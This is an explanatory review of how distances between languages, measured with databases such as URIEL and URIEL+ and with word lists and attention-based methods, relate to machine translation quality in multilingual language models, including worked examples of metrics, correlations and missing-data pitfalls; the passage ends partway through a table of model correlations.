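# Language distance and the quality of machine translation by multilingual language models

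## What are multilingual translation models, and in what ways do languages differ?

Machine translation is the use of computers to translate text from one language into another. Engineers once built a separate system for each pair of languages. A multilingual translation model instead uses one neural network to translate between many pairs, and may handle dozens or hundreds of languages. The same model can translate a set of sentences well into German but badly into Fijian, and the languages with poor results tend to be far from English in ancestry and structure.

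Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, offer a clear illustration. They gave more than 50 models the same 100 English sentences to translate into 29 languages and then, in a separate request, back into English. Three smaller language models compared each returned sentence with the original and graded from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning had survived. The published scores rescale those grades to run from 0 to 1. On the 50 hardest sentences, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0.93 for Czech, 0.92 for German, 0.65 for Kinyarwanda and 0.62 for Fijian. On the judges' own scale that is about 4.7 for German and 3.5 for Fijian, where 5 means that the key meaning came through whole and 3 that some substantial part of it did not. Weaker models fall much further: Mistral Small 3.2 scored 0.83 for German and 0.01 for Fijian. (A round trip cannot show which of the two legs went wrong.)

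Scores do not consistently fall with distance from English, though. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.90 for Chinese and 0.86 for Japanese, neither of which is related to English, and 0.92 for Maltese, a relative of Arabic. Chinese and Japanese have plenty of text on the web. Maltese has very little, but it is an official language of the European Union, and Burkert and colleagues suggest that carefully translated text and institutional investment make up for the shortage. A bad translation may therefore result from the scarcity of text in a language or from the language's difference from English, and the two often occur together.

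### Two kinds of translation system

The older design is the encoder-decoder. Its best-known multilingual example is NLLB-200, which Meta released in July 2022 with the paper *No Language Left Behind*. NLLB-200 only translates, among 202 languages. Software first cuts the source sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The encoder turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects the token's role in the sentence. The decoder then writes the translation one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the encoder's vectors and the tokens already written, and a search procedure, usually beam search, chooses among them. Beam search extends several of the most probable partial translations at once, because the most likely first word does not always lead to the most likely sentence. A short code specifies the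 output language. Such a model learns mostly from parallel text, meaning sentences paired with their translations.

A general language model has a decoder-only design, meaning it has no separate encoder. It learns by predicting the next token in a vast body of text, much of it English, and further training teaches it to follow instructions. The user asks for a translation in the prompt, and the model generates it as a continuation of that text. Chat systems such as GPT and Claude translate this way. So does Tower+, whose developers further trained Google's general model Gemma 2 for translation in 22 languages. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza, 2026) tested Tower+ alongside NLLB-200.

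The two designs have become less distinct. In *Omnilingual MT*, Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues (2026) built a translator of each kind from Meta's Llama 3. The decoder-only version covers about 1,600 languages, while the encoder-decoder version translates from 1,600 languages into 250.

In both designs, every language uses the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. When training on Spanish text changes a parameter, that parameter changes for Kinyarwanda too. The change can improve the model's handling of Kinyarwanda, which is called cross-lingual transfer, or worsen it, which is called interference. *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), a review, describes both effects and links interference to growing structural diversity among the languages.

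The languages also share one vocabulary of tokens, whose size engineers fix before training. A Qwen3 model examined in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) has 151,669 entries in its vocabulary, and Omnilingual MT has about 256,000. Common words in the dominant languages each get their own entry, while a single Tigrinya word may be split into several tokens.

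### High-resource and low-resource languages

A high-resource language has a great deal of digital text for training and a low-resource language has little. Researchers have never settled where the line falls. *Neural Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2021), a survey, found no agreed minimum. Some early work counted even a million parallel sentences as low-resource, while later work tended to use the label for language pairs with fewer than half a million, and "extremely low-resource" for pairs with fewer than 100,000. The NLLB team drew its line at one million. Alastruey and colleagues kept that line and divided the territory on either side of it:

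| Band | Parallel texts, mostly single sentences |
|---|---|
| High-resource | more than 50 million |
| Mid-resource | 1 million to 50 million |
| Low-resource | 40,000 to 1 million |
| Extremely low-resource | 1,000 to 40,000 |
| Zero-resource | fewer than 1,000 |

The mark at 40,000 corresponds roughly to a Bible translation plus one other source. For many languages, the Bible is the largest parallel text.

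General language models learn mainly from text without translations, so researchers studying them more often look at a language's share of the web. In Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, Burkert and colleagues put English at 41% of pages, German at about 6% and Fijian at 0.0001%. These figures are only a proxy for the real training data, which developers seldom describe in enough detail. The software that identifies a page's language probably also undercounts some languages with non-Latin scripts.

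A language's resource level is not determined by how many people speak it. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but makes up only 0.010% of Common Crawl, while Icelandic, with about 370,000 speakers, has nearly four times that share. Burkert and colleagues note that the web in the Philippines is largely in English.

### How languages differ

One short sentence in English, Turkish and Japanese shows several ways languages differ. Hyphens separate the meaningful parts of a word, and capitals stand for grammatical markers.

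| Language | Sentence | Part by part |
|---|---|---|
| English | The teacher did not read the letter. | (as written) |
| Turkish | Öğretmen mektub-u oku-ma-dı. | teacher letter-OBJECT read-not-PAST |
| Japanese | Sensei wa tegami o yom-ana-katta. | teacher TOPIC letter OBJECT read-not-PAST |

Languages differ in word order. English puts the verb between the subject and the object, while Turkish and Japanese put it at the end. In a count of more than 5,000 languages, about 43% had the Turkish order and 40% the English one. Verb-final languages also tend to put the main word of other phrases last. In English the preposition comes first, as in "in the house", while the Japanese equivalent is *ie de*, literally "house in". Linguists call phrases with the main word last head-final. Word order is also stricter in some languages than in others. Russian marks the object with an ending, so speakers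 can move it for emphasis, which English mostly doesn't allow.

Languages also differ in **word structure**, or morphology. The Turkish verb *okumadı* corresponds to three English words, "did not read". Turkish is an agglutinative language, which means it strings together suffixes that each carry one meaning. A fusional language such as Spanish packs several meanings into one ending. In *leyó*, "he or she read", the final vowel signals past tense, third person and singular. In an isolating language such as Chinese, words hardly change form.

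Languages differ in their consonants and vowels, and in the rules for combining them. A text translator processes no audio, so these differences can affect it only through spelling. For example, Turkish suffixes change their vowels to match the word they attach to, so "did not" is written *-madı* after *oku-* ("read") but *-medi* after *gel-* ("come").

**Script.** In Japanese, the sentence above is 先生は手紙を読まなかった, which has no spaces and shares no letters with the Turkish version. Script can vary independently of the rest of a language. Turkey replaced the Arabic script with the Latin one in 1928, but Turkish grammar stayed the same. Hindi and Urdu have nearly the same everyday grammar but different scripts.

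**Ancestry and location.** Languages that descend from a common ancestor form a family. The Indo-European family includes Polish, Albanian and Nepali, as well as English and German, which belong to its Germanic branch. Basque has no known living relative. Location matters because neighbouring languages borrow from each other even when they are unrelated. The Turkish word for "letter", *mektup*, comes from Arabic, which belongs to a different family.

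Typology classifies languages by their structural features, regardless of descent. Linguists keep it separate from the family tree because languages from different families can have similar structures. The Turkish and Japanese sentences match almost piece for piece, down to the order of "read", "not" and past tense inside the verb, yet Turkish belongs to the Turkic family and Japanese to the Japonic. A minority of linguists have argued that the two share a remote ancestor, but most reject this. Related languages can also differ in structure. Hindi is distantly related to English, but it puts its verbs last and its equivalents of "in" and "from" after the noun, much as Japanese does.

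Related languages usually resemble each other because they inherited much of their structure from a common ancestor, and they are often spoken near each other. Researchers can measure each kind of difference separately, most often with a database called URIEL, but the measurements tend to be correlated.

### Test sentences and scores

To compare languages fairly, researchers need the same content in all of them, which the FLORES+ dataset provides. It contains English sentences taken equally from Wikinews, Wikijunior and Wikivoyage, along with human translations into more than 200 languages. Hirak and colleagues use 997 of these sentences. Researchers can therefore test a model on any pair of languages in either direction, using the human translation as the reference. They commonly use three automatic scores to rate the model's translations.

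BLEU measures the proportion of words in the model's output, and of runs of two, three and four words, that also occur in the reference. It combines the four proportions by a geometric mean, lowers the result if the output is shorter than the reference, and reports a score from 0 to 100 for the whole test set. A word counts only if it matches exactly. If the reference is *Öğretmen mektubu okumadı* and the model writes *Öğretmen mektubu okumamış* ("apparently the teacher did not read the letter"), the last word does not count as a match, although only its final suffix differs.

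chrF++ mostly compares runs of one to six characters, and adds single words and pairs of words. It would reward the shared *okuma-*. The score combines precision (how much of the output is in the reference) with recall (how much of the reference is in the output), gives recall more weight, and also runs from 0 to 100. Hirak and colleagues prefer it to BLEU for languages with rich word structure.

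COMET is a neural network trained on translations that people had graded. It predicts a grade from the source sentence, the model's output and the reference translation, usually on a scale of about 0 to 1. It can recognise a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference, but it is less reliable in languages that its training data barely covered.

### Correlation and regression

Most research on language distance asks whether one column of numbers rises or falls with another. The five languages below are invented.

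| Language | Distance from English | Parallel sentences | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 100 million | 65 |
| B | 0.2 | 10 million | 60 |
| C | 0.4 | 100,000 | 50 |
| D | 0.6 | 1 million | 52 |
| E | 0.7 | 10,000 | 38 |

Pearson's correlation, written *r*, measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Here, *r* between distance and chrF++ is −0.92. Spearman's correlation uses ranks instead of the raw numbers, so it measures only how consistently the more distant language has the lower score, and a single extreme value cannot distort it much. It is −0.90 here rather than −1 because C and D are out of order.

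Linear regression fits a line to the data and so measures how much scores drop with distance, which a correlation does not. The regression coefficient for distance is the slope of that line. Here it is about −37, so a language 0.1 further from English scores on average 3.7 points lower.

A regression can also include several explanatory variables, and each coefficient then describes the change associated with one variable while the others stay fixed. Adding the amount of parallel text shrinks the coefficient for distance from −37 to about −12, and each tenfold increase in text is associated with a gain of nearly 5 points. Languages C and D illustrate why the coefficient shrinks, since D is further from English than C but has ten times the text and scores slightly higher. In these invented figures, much of the apparent effect of distance came from a shortage of text in the distant languages.

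Distance and sentence counts are measured in different units, so researchers often standardise them first. Each coefficient then gives the change in score when that factor increases by one standard deviation (a typical step), so readers can compare the factors. Researchers also report *R*², the share of the variation in scores that the fitted equation accounts for. In this example, *R*² is 0.85 with distance alone.

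## How is the distance between two languages calculated?

Researchers usually take precomputed language distances from URIEL, a database that linguists at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh released in 2017 along with lang2vec, a tool for querying it. *URIEL and lang2vec* (Littell, Mortensen and colleagues, 2017) describes how they built the database, mainly to supply descriptions of languages to models that learn several at once, but explains little about how they calculated the distances. *A Reproducibility Study on Quantifying Language Similarity* (Toossi, Huai and colleagues, 2024) counted 198 citations of URIEL by February 2024 and tried to work out the method from the published numbers.

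### From linguistic databases to ones and zeros

URIEL gathers facts that linguists had already recorded. Most of the grammatical facts come from the World Atlas of Language Structures (WALS), which classifies languages by features such as word order. A smaller database, Syntactic Structures of the World's Languages (SSWL), adds more. Littell and colleagues also searched the short prose descriptions in Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, for formulas such as "SVO" (subject, verb, object). The lists of speech sounds come from PHOIBLE, which merges seven older collections, and the family tree comes from Glottolog, another catalogue of languages.

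These sources all use different formats, so Littell and colleagues turned their contents into yes-or-no features. A 1 means that the language has the feature, a 0 means that it lacks it, and a dash means that no source has the answer. Four of the grammatical features look like this (an adposition is a preposition, like English "in", or its equivalent after the noun):

| Language | Subject before verb | Subject after verb | Adposition before noun | Adposition after noun |
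|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Malagasy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kazakh | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row is a vector. A language can have a 1 for two competing features if speakers normally use both. This coding can count a single difference twice. English and Kazakh differ here only in the position of the adposition, but that changes two entries.

Where several sources cover the same feature, URIEL offers different ways to merge them. The union records a 1 if any source has a 1, and the average records 0.5 if two sources disagree. Both leave a gap if no source has a value. A method called k-nearest neighbours fills these gaps by guessing from the ten most similar languages, judged by ancestry, location and known features. For example, the sources as URIEL indexed them had no syntactic data for Slovak, but it is safe to assume that Slovak resembles Czech. Littell and colleagues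 tested the method on known values and reported that its guesses were right 93% of the time. They left the details to "a future article", and Toossi and colleagues could not reproduce the guesses without those details.

### The distance formula

The calculation starts from cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

S(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For vectors of ones and zeros, the top is the number of features both languages have, and each vector's length is the square root of the number of features its language has. Features both languages lack add nothing to the similarity.

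The documentation of lang2vec defines distance as the cosine distance, 1 − S. URIEL's own documentation describes an angular distance instead, based on the angle between the vectors. Since no entry is negative, that angle never exceeds 90 degrees, and doubling the usual formula stretches the result to run from 0 to 1:

distance = (2/π) · arccos(S)

Two languages with the vectors (1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1) share two features, and each has three, so S = 2/(√3 · √3) = 2/3. Their cosine distance is 0.333 and their doubled angular distance is 0.535.

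Toossi and colleagues tried each formula with each way of merging the sources, and checked how many of URIEL's published distances they could reproduce to two decimal places. The doubled angular distance on union vectors reproduced 93% of the syntactic distances, 95% of the phonological and 99% of the inventory distances. Cosine distance on the same vectors reproduced 24%, 62% and 40%. URIEL therefore almost certainly uses the angular formula, though nobody has explained the remaining few percent. The choice of formula can change a Pearson correlation or a regression coefficient, but not a Spearman correlation, because both distances fall steadily as similarity rises and so rank pairs of languages in the same order.

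### The six distances

| Distance | What it compares | Sources | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | Grammar, such as word order | WALS, SSWL, Ethnologue | 103 |
| Phonological | General properties of the sound system, such as the shape of syllables | WALS, Ethnologue | 28 |
| Inventory | Which classes of speech sound occur, such as the "th" sounds of English | PHOIBLE | 158 |
| Featural | All the features above | All the above | 289 |
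| Genetic | Membership of families and branches | Glottolog | One per family or branch |
| Geographic | Location | Glottolog, WALS, SSWL | One point per language |

Featural distance may sound like a balanced summary of a language's structure, but 186 of its 289 features concern sounds.

For genetic distance, each language family and branch is a feature. In a shortened example from Littell and colleagues, English has a 1 for Indo-European, Germanic and West Germanic, Swedish has a 1 for Indo-European, Germanic and North Germanic, and French has a 1 for Indo-European and Romance. The angular formula gives a distance of 0.54 between English and Swedish and 0.73 between English and French. The full vectors include many more branches, so URIEL's values differ. Languages from separate families share no features, so their distance is 1.

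Geographic distance is the length of the shortest path over the Earth's surface between the points assigned to two languages, divided by the greatest possible distance. Littell and colleagues warn that these points are abstractions, since no single place represents English. URIEL puts English in England and French in France, so the distance between them rounds to 0.00, although most speakers of each language live elsewhere.

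### What happens when data are missing

URIEL publishes distances among 4,005 languages, about 16 million pairs counting both directions. Toossi and colleagues found that 1,251 of these languages, or 31%, have no typological data of any kind. Syntactic data are missing for 43% of the languages, sound inventory data for 63%, and phonological data for 73%. It follows that 68% of URIEL's syntactic distances and 93% of its phonological distances involve at least one language without data of that kind. Even among languages with some syntactic data, the most common number of known features is between 11 and 15 out of 103.

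URIEL still gives all of these pairs a distance. Toossi and colleagues inferred that it treats a language's missing values as 0 if only some are missing, and as 1 if all are missing. They found no justification for this in the documentation.

In the four-feature example, the second language appears closer to the first when fewer of its features have been recorded. If linguists have recorded only its first and last features, its vector becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), the similarity rises to 0.816, and the distance falls from 0.535 to 0.392. If they have recorded none, the vector becomes (1, 1, 1, 1) and the distance falls to 0.333.

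Missing values can also increase the calculated distance between languages. Two languages that both have the vector (1, 0, 1, 1) are at distance 0. If the last two values are missing for one of them and are treated as 0, its vector becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and the distance rises to 0.61.

If a language has no data, its similarity to a language with k ones among n features is always √(k/n), which depends only on the second language. All languages without data are therefore the same distance from English, whatever their grammar, and at distance 0 from each other.

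### URIEL+

*URIEL+* (Khan, Shipton et al., 2024) added or updated five databases to repair these faults. The largest contribution came from Grambank, which covers the grammar of about 2,500 languages. The others cover pidgins and creoles, dialects of English, ancient and reconstructed languages, and the sounds of South American indigenous languages. The number of languages with enough data for a featural distance rose from 2,724 to 4,366, and even Arabic gained syntactic data for the first time. *URIEL+* also introduced features for word structure.

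Most features in URIEL concerned sounds, but after the additions in URIEL+, 607 of the 800 features concern grammar and 193 concern sounds. A result obtained with featural distance from URIEL may therefore not hold for the measure of the same name in URIEL+.

By default, URIEL+ uses union vectors and the doubled angular distance, and it returns no distance for two languages that have no recorded features in common. Khan and colleagues illustrate the improvement with Croatian and Serbian, which are close enough that many linguists treat them as one language:

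| Distance between Croatian and Serbian | URIEL | URIEL+ |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Syntactic | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Phonological | 0.83 | not available |
| Inventory | 0.68 | not available |
| Featural | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The old featural distance of 0.90 is close to the maximum. The new value of 0.00 is far more plausible, but it presumably reflects grammar alone, since URIEL+ has no sound data to compare for the pair.

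After the merger, 87% of the values in the URIEL+ table are missing, partly because each new database added features that the earlier ones had not recorded. Users who need a distance for every pair can fill the gaps by imputation, which estimates missing values statistically from the known ones. Khan and colleagues tested several methods by hiding 20% of the known values and trying to recover them. The best, SoftImpute, fits a small number of underlying patterns that could account for the whole table. It recovered 89% of the hidden values correctly, compared with 80% for a simple baseline that used averages. These figures probably overstate its accuracy on values that are actually missing, because the test used only recorded values, and SoftImpute has less data to estimate from when a language has few records.

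URIEL+ also provides scores that indicate how reliable a distance is. The completeness score is 1 minus the average share of missing values in the two languages, so if one language is missing 20% of its values and the other 90%, the pair scores 0.45. The consistency score measures how often sources agree. A high consistency score can reflect a lack of data, because a feature with only one source counts as perfect agreement, and so does a language with no features.

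It is harder to tell whether the distances are correct, since there is no agreed true value to compare them with. Khan and colleagues compared them with a more careful measure, published by the linguists Harald Hammarström and Loretta O'Connor in 2013, which allows for features that tend to occur together. Across 20 pairs of indigenous languages from Central and South America, the rank correlation with that measure was −0.05 for URIEL and 0.19 for URIEL+, and with so few pairs the difference was not statistically significant. In URIEL, the distance between Cuna and Boruca is 0.00, and both are exactly 0.80 from Quiche. The same pattern would appear if the vectors for Cuna and Boruca were empty and had been filled with ones.

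Redundant features may be part of the problem. In *Less is More*, Ng, Hoang and Lee (2025) removed overlapping and uninformative features from URIEL+ and compared the resulting distances with Hammarström and O'Connor's measure on 28 language pairs. The rank correlation was 0.26 with the full set of 800 features and 0.36 with the best smaller set, which had 300. Neither correlation was statistically significant. The evidence that these distances match linguists' own judgements is weak, at least for languages like these.

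Researchers still use both versions. Qian and Scherrer took their distances from the original URIEL, as did *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), which compares language models trained on one language each. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) used URIEL+ after filling in its missing values with SoftImpute.

### Word lists and other measures

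An older approach compares words instead of grammatical features. The linguist Morris Swadesh drew up lists of concepts that every language should have a word for, such as "I", "you" and "water". The Automated Similarity Judgment Program (ASJP) has collected such lists for thousands of languages, written in a simple phonetic code so that differences in spelling and script do not matter. The distance between two words is the smallest number of letters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one word into the other, divided by the length of the longer word. For "you", the ASJP lists have *do* in Western Frisian and *du* in Danish. One letter out of two differs, so the distance is 0.5. For "we", *vEi* and *vi* differ by one letter out of three, which gives 0.33. The distance between the languages is the average over the whole list.

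van der Goot, Ploeger and colleagues (2025), in *DistaLs*, put this measure into a toolkit with 16 others. The toolkit compares languages by their features, family tree, location and script, and also by their number of speakers, the size of their Wikipedias and the frequency of letter sequences in their texts. All the distances run from 0 to 1. When DistaLs uses URIEL's features, it drops any feature that is missing for either language, and it gives no distance unless both languages have values for at least a quarter of the features. These are its results for two pairs of languages:

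| Measure | Western Frisian and Danish | Dutch and Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Family tree | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| URIEL features | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| Grambank grammar | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| PHOIBLE sounds | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| ASJP word list | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Script | 0.00 | 0.67 |

Western Frisian and Danish are both Germanic languages, while Dutch and Mandarin are unrelated, and most of the measures place the first pair closer together. The comparison of PHOIBLE sounds hardly distinguishes the two pairs. It counts only exact matches between phonetic symbols, so two slightly different vowels count as completely different. Inventory distance in URIEL compares broader classes of sound, so this problem affects it less.

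The measures agree surprisingly little across all the languages in the toolkit. Distances based on URIEL's features and on Grambank's grammar both describe structure, but their correlation is only 0.23. The correlation between featural distance and family-tree distance is 0.14 when URIEL's gaps are left empty and 0.47 when k-nearest-neighbours imputation fills them. These two figures cover different sets of languages, so they are not strictly comparable, but one would expect a rise because the method copies missing features from related languages. An imputed structural distance therefore partly measures ancestry, and a study that uses it can't cleanly separate structure from ancestry.

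Another line of work keeps URIEL+'s information and changes the mathematics. *Modality Matching Matters* (2025) argues that one formula cannot suit locations, family trees and grammatical features alike, and proposes a separate method for each:

- **Geography.** Each language becomes a distribution of speakers over countries, and the distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose that all speakers of one language live in one place, and that half the speakers of another live there too while the rest live 4,000 km away. The cheapest plan moves half the speakers 4,000 km. That is 2,000 km per speaker on average, or 0.1 after division by half the Earth's circumference.
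- **Ancestry.** URIEL's vectors count a shared family and a shared small branch equally, so they blur the difference between close and remote relatives. The new method places the whole Glottolog tree in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry in which the available room grows exponentially with distance from the centre. A family tree's branches multiply in much the same way, so the tree fits with little distortion.
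- **Structure.** An algorithm sorts features that tend to occur together into groups, and describes each language by its probable type in each group. Verb-final order and its usual companions then no longer count as many separate differences.

Averaging the three distances gives a single composite score. The paper tests these measures by using them to choose a training language for a given target language, then measuring how much performance is lost compared with the best available choice. In machine translation, the loss with URIEL+ was 12.5%, and the new genetic distance reduced it by 4.5 percentage points. In one topic-classification test, the new genetic distance increased the loss by 2.7 points.

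Ng, Rifandi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer*, ran a wider comparison with ten tasks and six distances, including ASJP, script and Wikipedia size. The best distance varied with the task, and even between tests of the same task. For translation, choosing the genetically closest training language lost 25% of the best achievable BLEU score, while choosing the typologically closest lost 33%. On one test of finding names in text, typological distance did best for the same model, but on another it lost 14%, compared with 5% for genetic distance. A distance that works well for picking a training language does not necessarily predict how well a model translates.

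### Distances from inside a translation model

Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2026) introduce the newest approach, Attention Transport Distance (ATD), in *Pretrained Multilingual Transformers Reveal Quantitative Distance Between Human Languages*. They derive the distance from the workings of M2M-100, an encoder-decoder translation model for 100 languages, without needing a linguistic database.

Each time such a model writes a token, it assigns an attention weight to every token of the source sentence. The weights add up to 1 and indicate which parts of the source the model is drawing on. Zhao and colleagues had M2M-100 translate the same English sentences into every other language. For each translation, they averaged the weights over all the output tokens to get a profile of how much attention each English token received. Profiles for different languages are comparable because they refer to the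 same English tokens, however many tokens the translations have.

The distance between two profiles is again a cost of moving weight, this time along the sentence:

W₂(P, Q) = √( min Σ γ(t, t′) · (t − t′)² )

Here γ(t, t′) is the amount of weight moved from position t to position t′, and the minimum is over all plans that turn P into Q. For a three-token sentence with the profiles P = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and Q = (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), the minimizing plan moves 0.2 from the first position to the second and 0.2 from the second to the third. The sum is 0.2 · 1² + 0.2 · 1² = 0.4, so the distance is √0.4, or about 0.63. The ATD is the average of these distances over the model's layers and all the sentences. Unlike URIEL's distances, it can exceed 1.

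Many of the results make linguistic sense. Czech and Slovak are 0.91 apart. Urdu is closer to Hindi (1.27) than to Persian (1.49), although it shares its script with Persian. Finnish and Estonian are closer to their unrelated neighbours Latvian and Lithuanian than to their distant relative Hungarian, which suggests that ATD is sensitive to borrowed vocabulary.

Using ATD to predict translation quality risks circularity, however, because the distances come from a model that itself translates some languages better than others. If M2M-100 is poorly trained on a language, its attention weights will be erratic, and the language will look distant from every other. Tamil and Amharic, which are among the languages M2M-100 translates worst, appear to be examples. Tamil's nearest neighbour is 2.53 away. Zhao and colleagues left 18 of the 99 languages out of their main analysis because the translations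 were too poor. When they put those languages back, the distances for them tended to be inflated. ATD would therefore correlate with M2M-100's translation scores even if real differences between languages had no effect. Using another model's scores would only partly solve the problem, since both models were probably trained on little text in the same languages.

It is also unclear what the attention weights represent. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) found that 80% to 91% of NLLB-200's attention went to punctuation, language codes and, above all, the end-of-sentence marker, rather than to words. Removing those tokens raised one of their measures of attention from 37% to 71% and revealed differences between languages that the raw figures had hidden. They did not test M2M-100, but if it behaves similarly, ATD would have the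 same problem, because its formula includes every source token.

### How errors in distances affect a correlation

Random errors in a distance measure usually weaken its correlation with translation quality. The errors in URIEL are not random, because the languages linguists have documented least also tend to have little digital text, and models translate those languages badly for reasons that may be unrelated to their structure. Such errors can hide a real relationship between distance and translation quality or create a false one.

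The five invented languages in the previous section show both. Their distances from English correlated at −0.92 with their chrF++ scores. Language E, with the least training text and the worst translations, was 0.7 from English. If E had no typological data and a default value put it at 0.3, that one wrong entry would halve the correlation to −0.46.

Now suppose that all five languages are really 0.4 from English, so distance explains none of the differences in their scores. C and E, which have the least text, are poorly documented, and the database lists both at 0.9. The correlation between the listed distances and the scores is then −0.79. This reflects only which languages linguists have studied, though it could be mistaken for strong evidence that distance harms translation.

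The false relationship is a realistic danger because filling gaps with zeros tends to push poorly documented languages away from well-documented ones. Suppose that English has 40 ones in its vector and another language has only five known features, all shared with English. The two languages agree on every feature recorded for both, but their similarity is only √(5/40) = 0.35, and their distance is 0.77.

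Leaving out languages without data removes many of the low-resource languages that the research is about. Imputation keeps them but makes structural distance partly a measure of ancestry. A simpler safeguard is to report how many features each distance is based on and to recompute the correlation using only well-documented languages. If the correlation changes a great deal, missing data may have produced part of the original result.

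## How closely does translation quality follow language distance?

Researchers linked translation quality to language distance well before multilingual neural models existed. *Predicting Success in Machine Translation* (Birch, Osborne and Koehn, 2008) compared statistical systems for all 110 ordered pairs of 11 European languages. These systems learn a table of short phrases and their translations from parallel text, then use it to translate new sentences. They were trained on European Parliament debates, with up to 44 million words per language. Every pair had a similar amount of text on the same subjects, so differences in training data can hardly explain the results.

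Birch and colleagues compared each language pair's BLEU score with three main properties. One was reordering, or how much word order changes in translation. Their algorithm finds neighbouring blocks of words whose translations appear in the opposite order, adds up the lengths of those blocks, and divides by the length of the sentence. In a simplified example, the English "teacher read letter" becomes "teacher letter read" in Turkish. Two one-word blocks swap places, so the score is 2/3. The average reordering score was 0.20 between Portuguese and Spanish and 0.64 between German and French.

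Another property was the number of different words in the text, which indicates how many forms each word takes. The Finnish text had 510,632 and the English text had 88,880. The last property was relatedness, the share of 200 basic meanings for which two languages use words of common origin. The list of these words did not include Finnish, so Birch and colleagues assigned it zero relatedness to every other language.

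| Property | *R*² with BLEU | *R*² without Finnish |
|---|---|---|
| Number of different words, target language | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Reordering | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Relatedness | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Number of different words, source language | 0.05 | 0.01 |

An *R*² of 0.37 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. Reordering, relatedness and the target vocabulary together accounted for 75% of the variation in BLEU, or 68% when Finnish was excluded. Related languages tend to have similar word order, but relatedness accounted for only 23% of the variation in reordering. Some language pairs, mainly German into Romance languages such as French, had good translations despite a lot of reordering.

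These figures are less certain than 110 pairs would suggest, because the pairs involve only 11 languages, ten of them Indo-European, and one unusual language affects 20 pairs. BLEU's exact matching also lowers scores in languages with many word forms. Still, because training data was held nearly equal, the figures are good evidence that differences between languages made statistical translation harder.

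### Which language should distance be measured from?

A multilingual model learns from many languages at once, so the distance between source and target may not be the only one that matters. Diandaru, Susanto and colleagues explored this in *Could We Have Had Better Multilingual LLMs* (2024) with Llama 2, a general language model that Meta trained mostly on English. They used the 7-billion-parameter version to translate from English into 41 languages, with one example translation in each prompt. Meta lists 26 of these languages in the training data. Each of the other 15 made up less than 0.005% of the data, if it appeared at all.

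All 26 listed languages scored above 10 BLEU, from 11 for Korean to 43 for Portuguese. Only four unlisted languages did, and each has a close relative on the list: Afrikaans (Dutch), Galician (Portuguese), Macedonian (Bulgarian) and Slovak (Czech). A listed relative was not always enough. Icelandic scored only 2.4, although Llama 2 was trained on Swedish, Norwegian and Danish, and Javanese scored 4.3 despite training on Indonesian. A larger version with 13 billion parameters raised Tagalog's score from 9.7 to 16.1, but Sinhala's only from 0.25 to 0.48.

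Diandaru and colleagues then took URIEL distances from each of the languages in Llama 2's training data, and checked which ones best predicted the scores. Across all 41 languages, syntactic distance from Swedish had a correlation of −0.67 with BLEU. Distance from Swedish or Catalan sometimes predicted quality about as well as distance from English, though Llama 2 had seen far less of either. Among the Germanic languages, syntactic distance from English had little or no correlation with quality, while distance from Dutch or Swedish did. (The number of Wikipedia articles in a language, a rough measure of its training data, had a correlation of up to 0.64.)

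Diandaru and colleagues suggest that a model centred on a language other than English might be more efficient. The correlations cannot test that, because every score came from a model trained mainly on English. Swedish and English are also similar enough that distance from either one ranks many languages in much the same order. Some correlations would also be large by chance, because the team calculated more than 900 for each translation score, across five distances and seven groups of languages. The Germanic group had only seven languages, so a correlation there must exceed 0.75 in size to reach the usual 5% significance level.

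If translation is hard because the model must rearrange sentences, the distance between source and target should matter most. If it is hard because the model handles English best, each language's distance from English may matter more, even when the model translates from Chinese into French. If a close relative in the training data can make up for a language's distance from English, as it seems to for Afrikaans, the distance to the nearest language that is well represented in that data matters most. Experiments that translate only from English cannot separate the first two possibilities, because English is both the source and the dominant training language.

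### Fifteen models and 22 language pairs

Qian and Scherrer measured the distance between source and target languages and tested 15 models on 22 language pairs, with 3,000 examples for each pair. Ten pairs do not involve English, such as Arabic–Hebrew and Korean–French, while six go from English and six into it. The models include dedicated translators such as NLLB-200 and Google Translate, and general models such as Qwen3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. They prompted for the translation alone, because some models add explanations that spoil the automatic scores. With an earlier prompt, 97% of Gemma 3's answers contained such extra text.

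The table gives Pearson correlations with COMET for six of the models.

| Model | Genetic | Geographic | Syntactic | Phonological | Inventory | Featural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.42 | 0.27 | −0.05 | −0.57 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.59 | 0.05 | 0.07 | −0.46 |
| Tower+ 72B | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.50 | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.17 | −0.33 | −0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | −0.37 |
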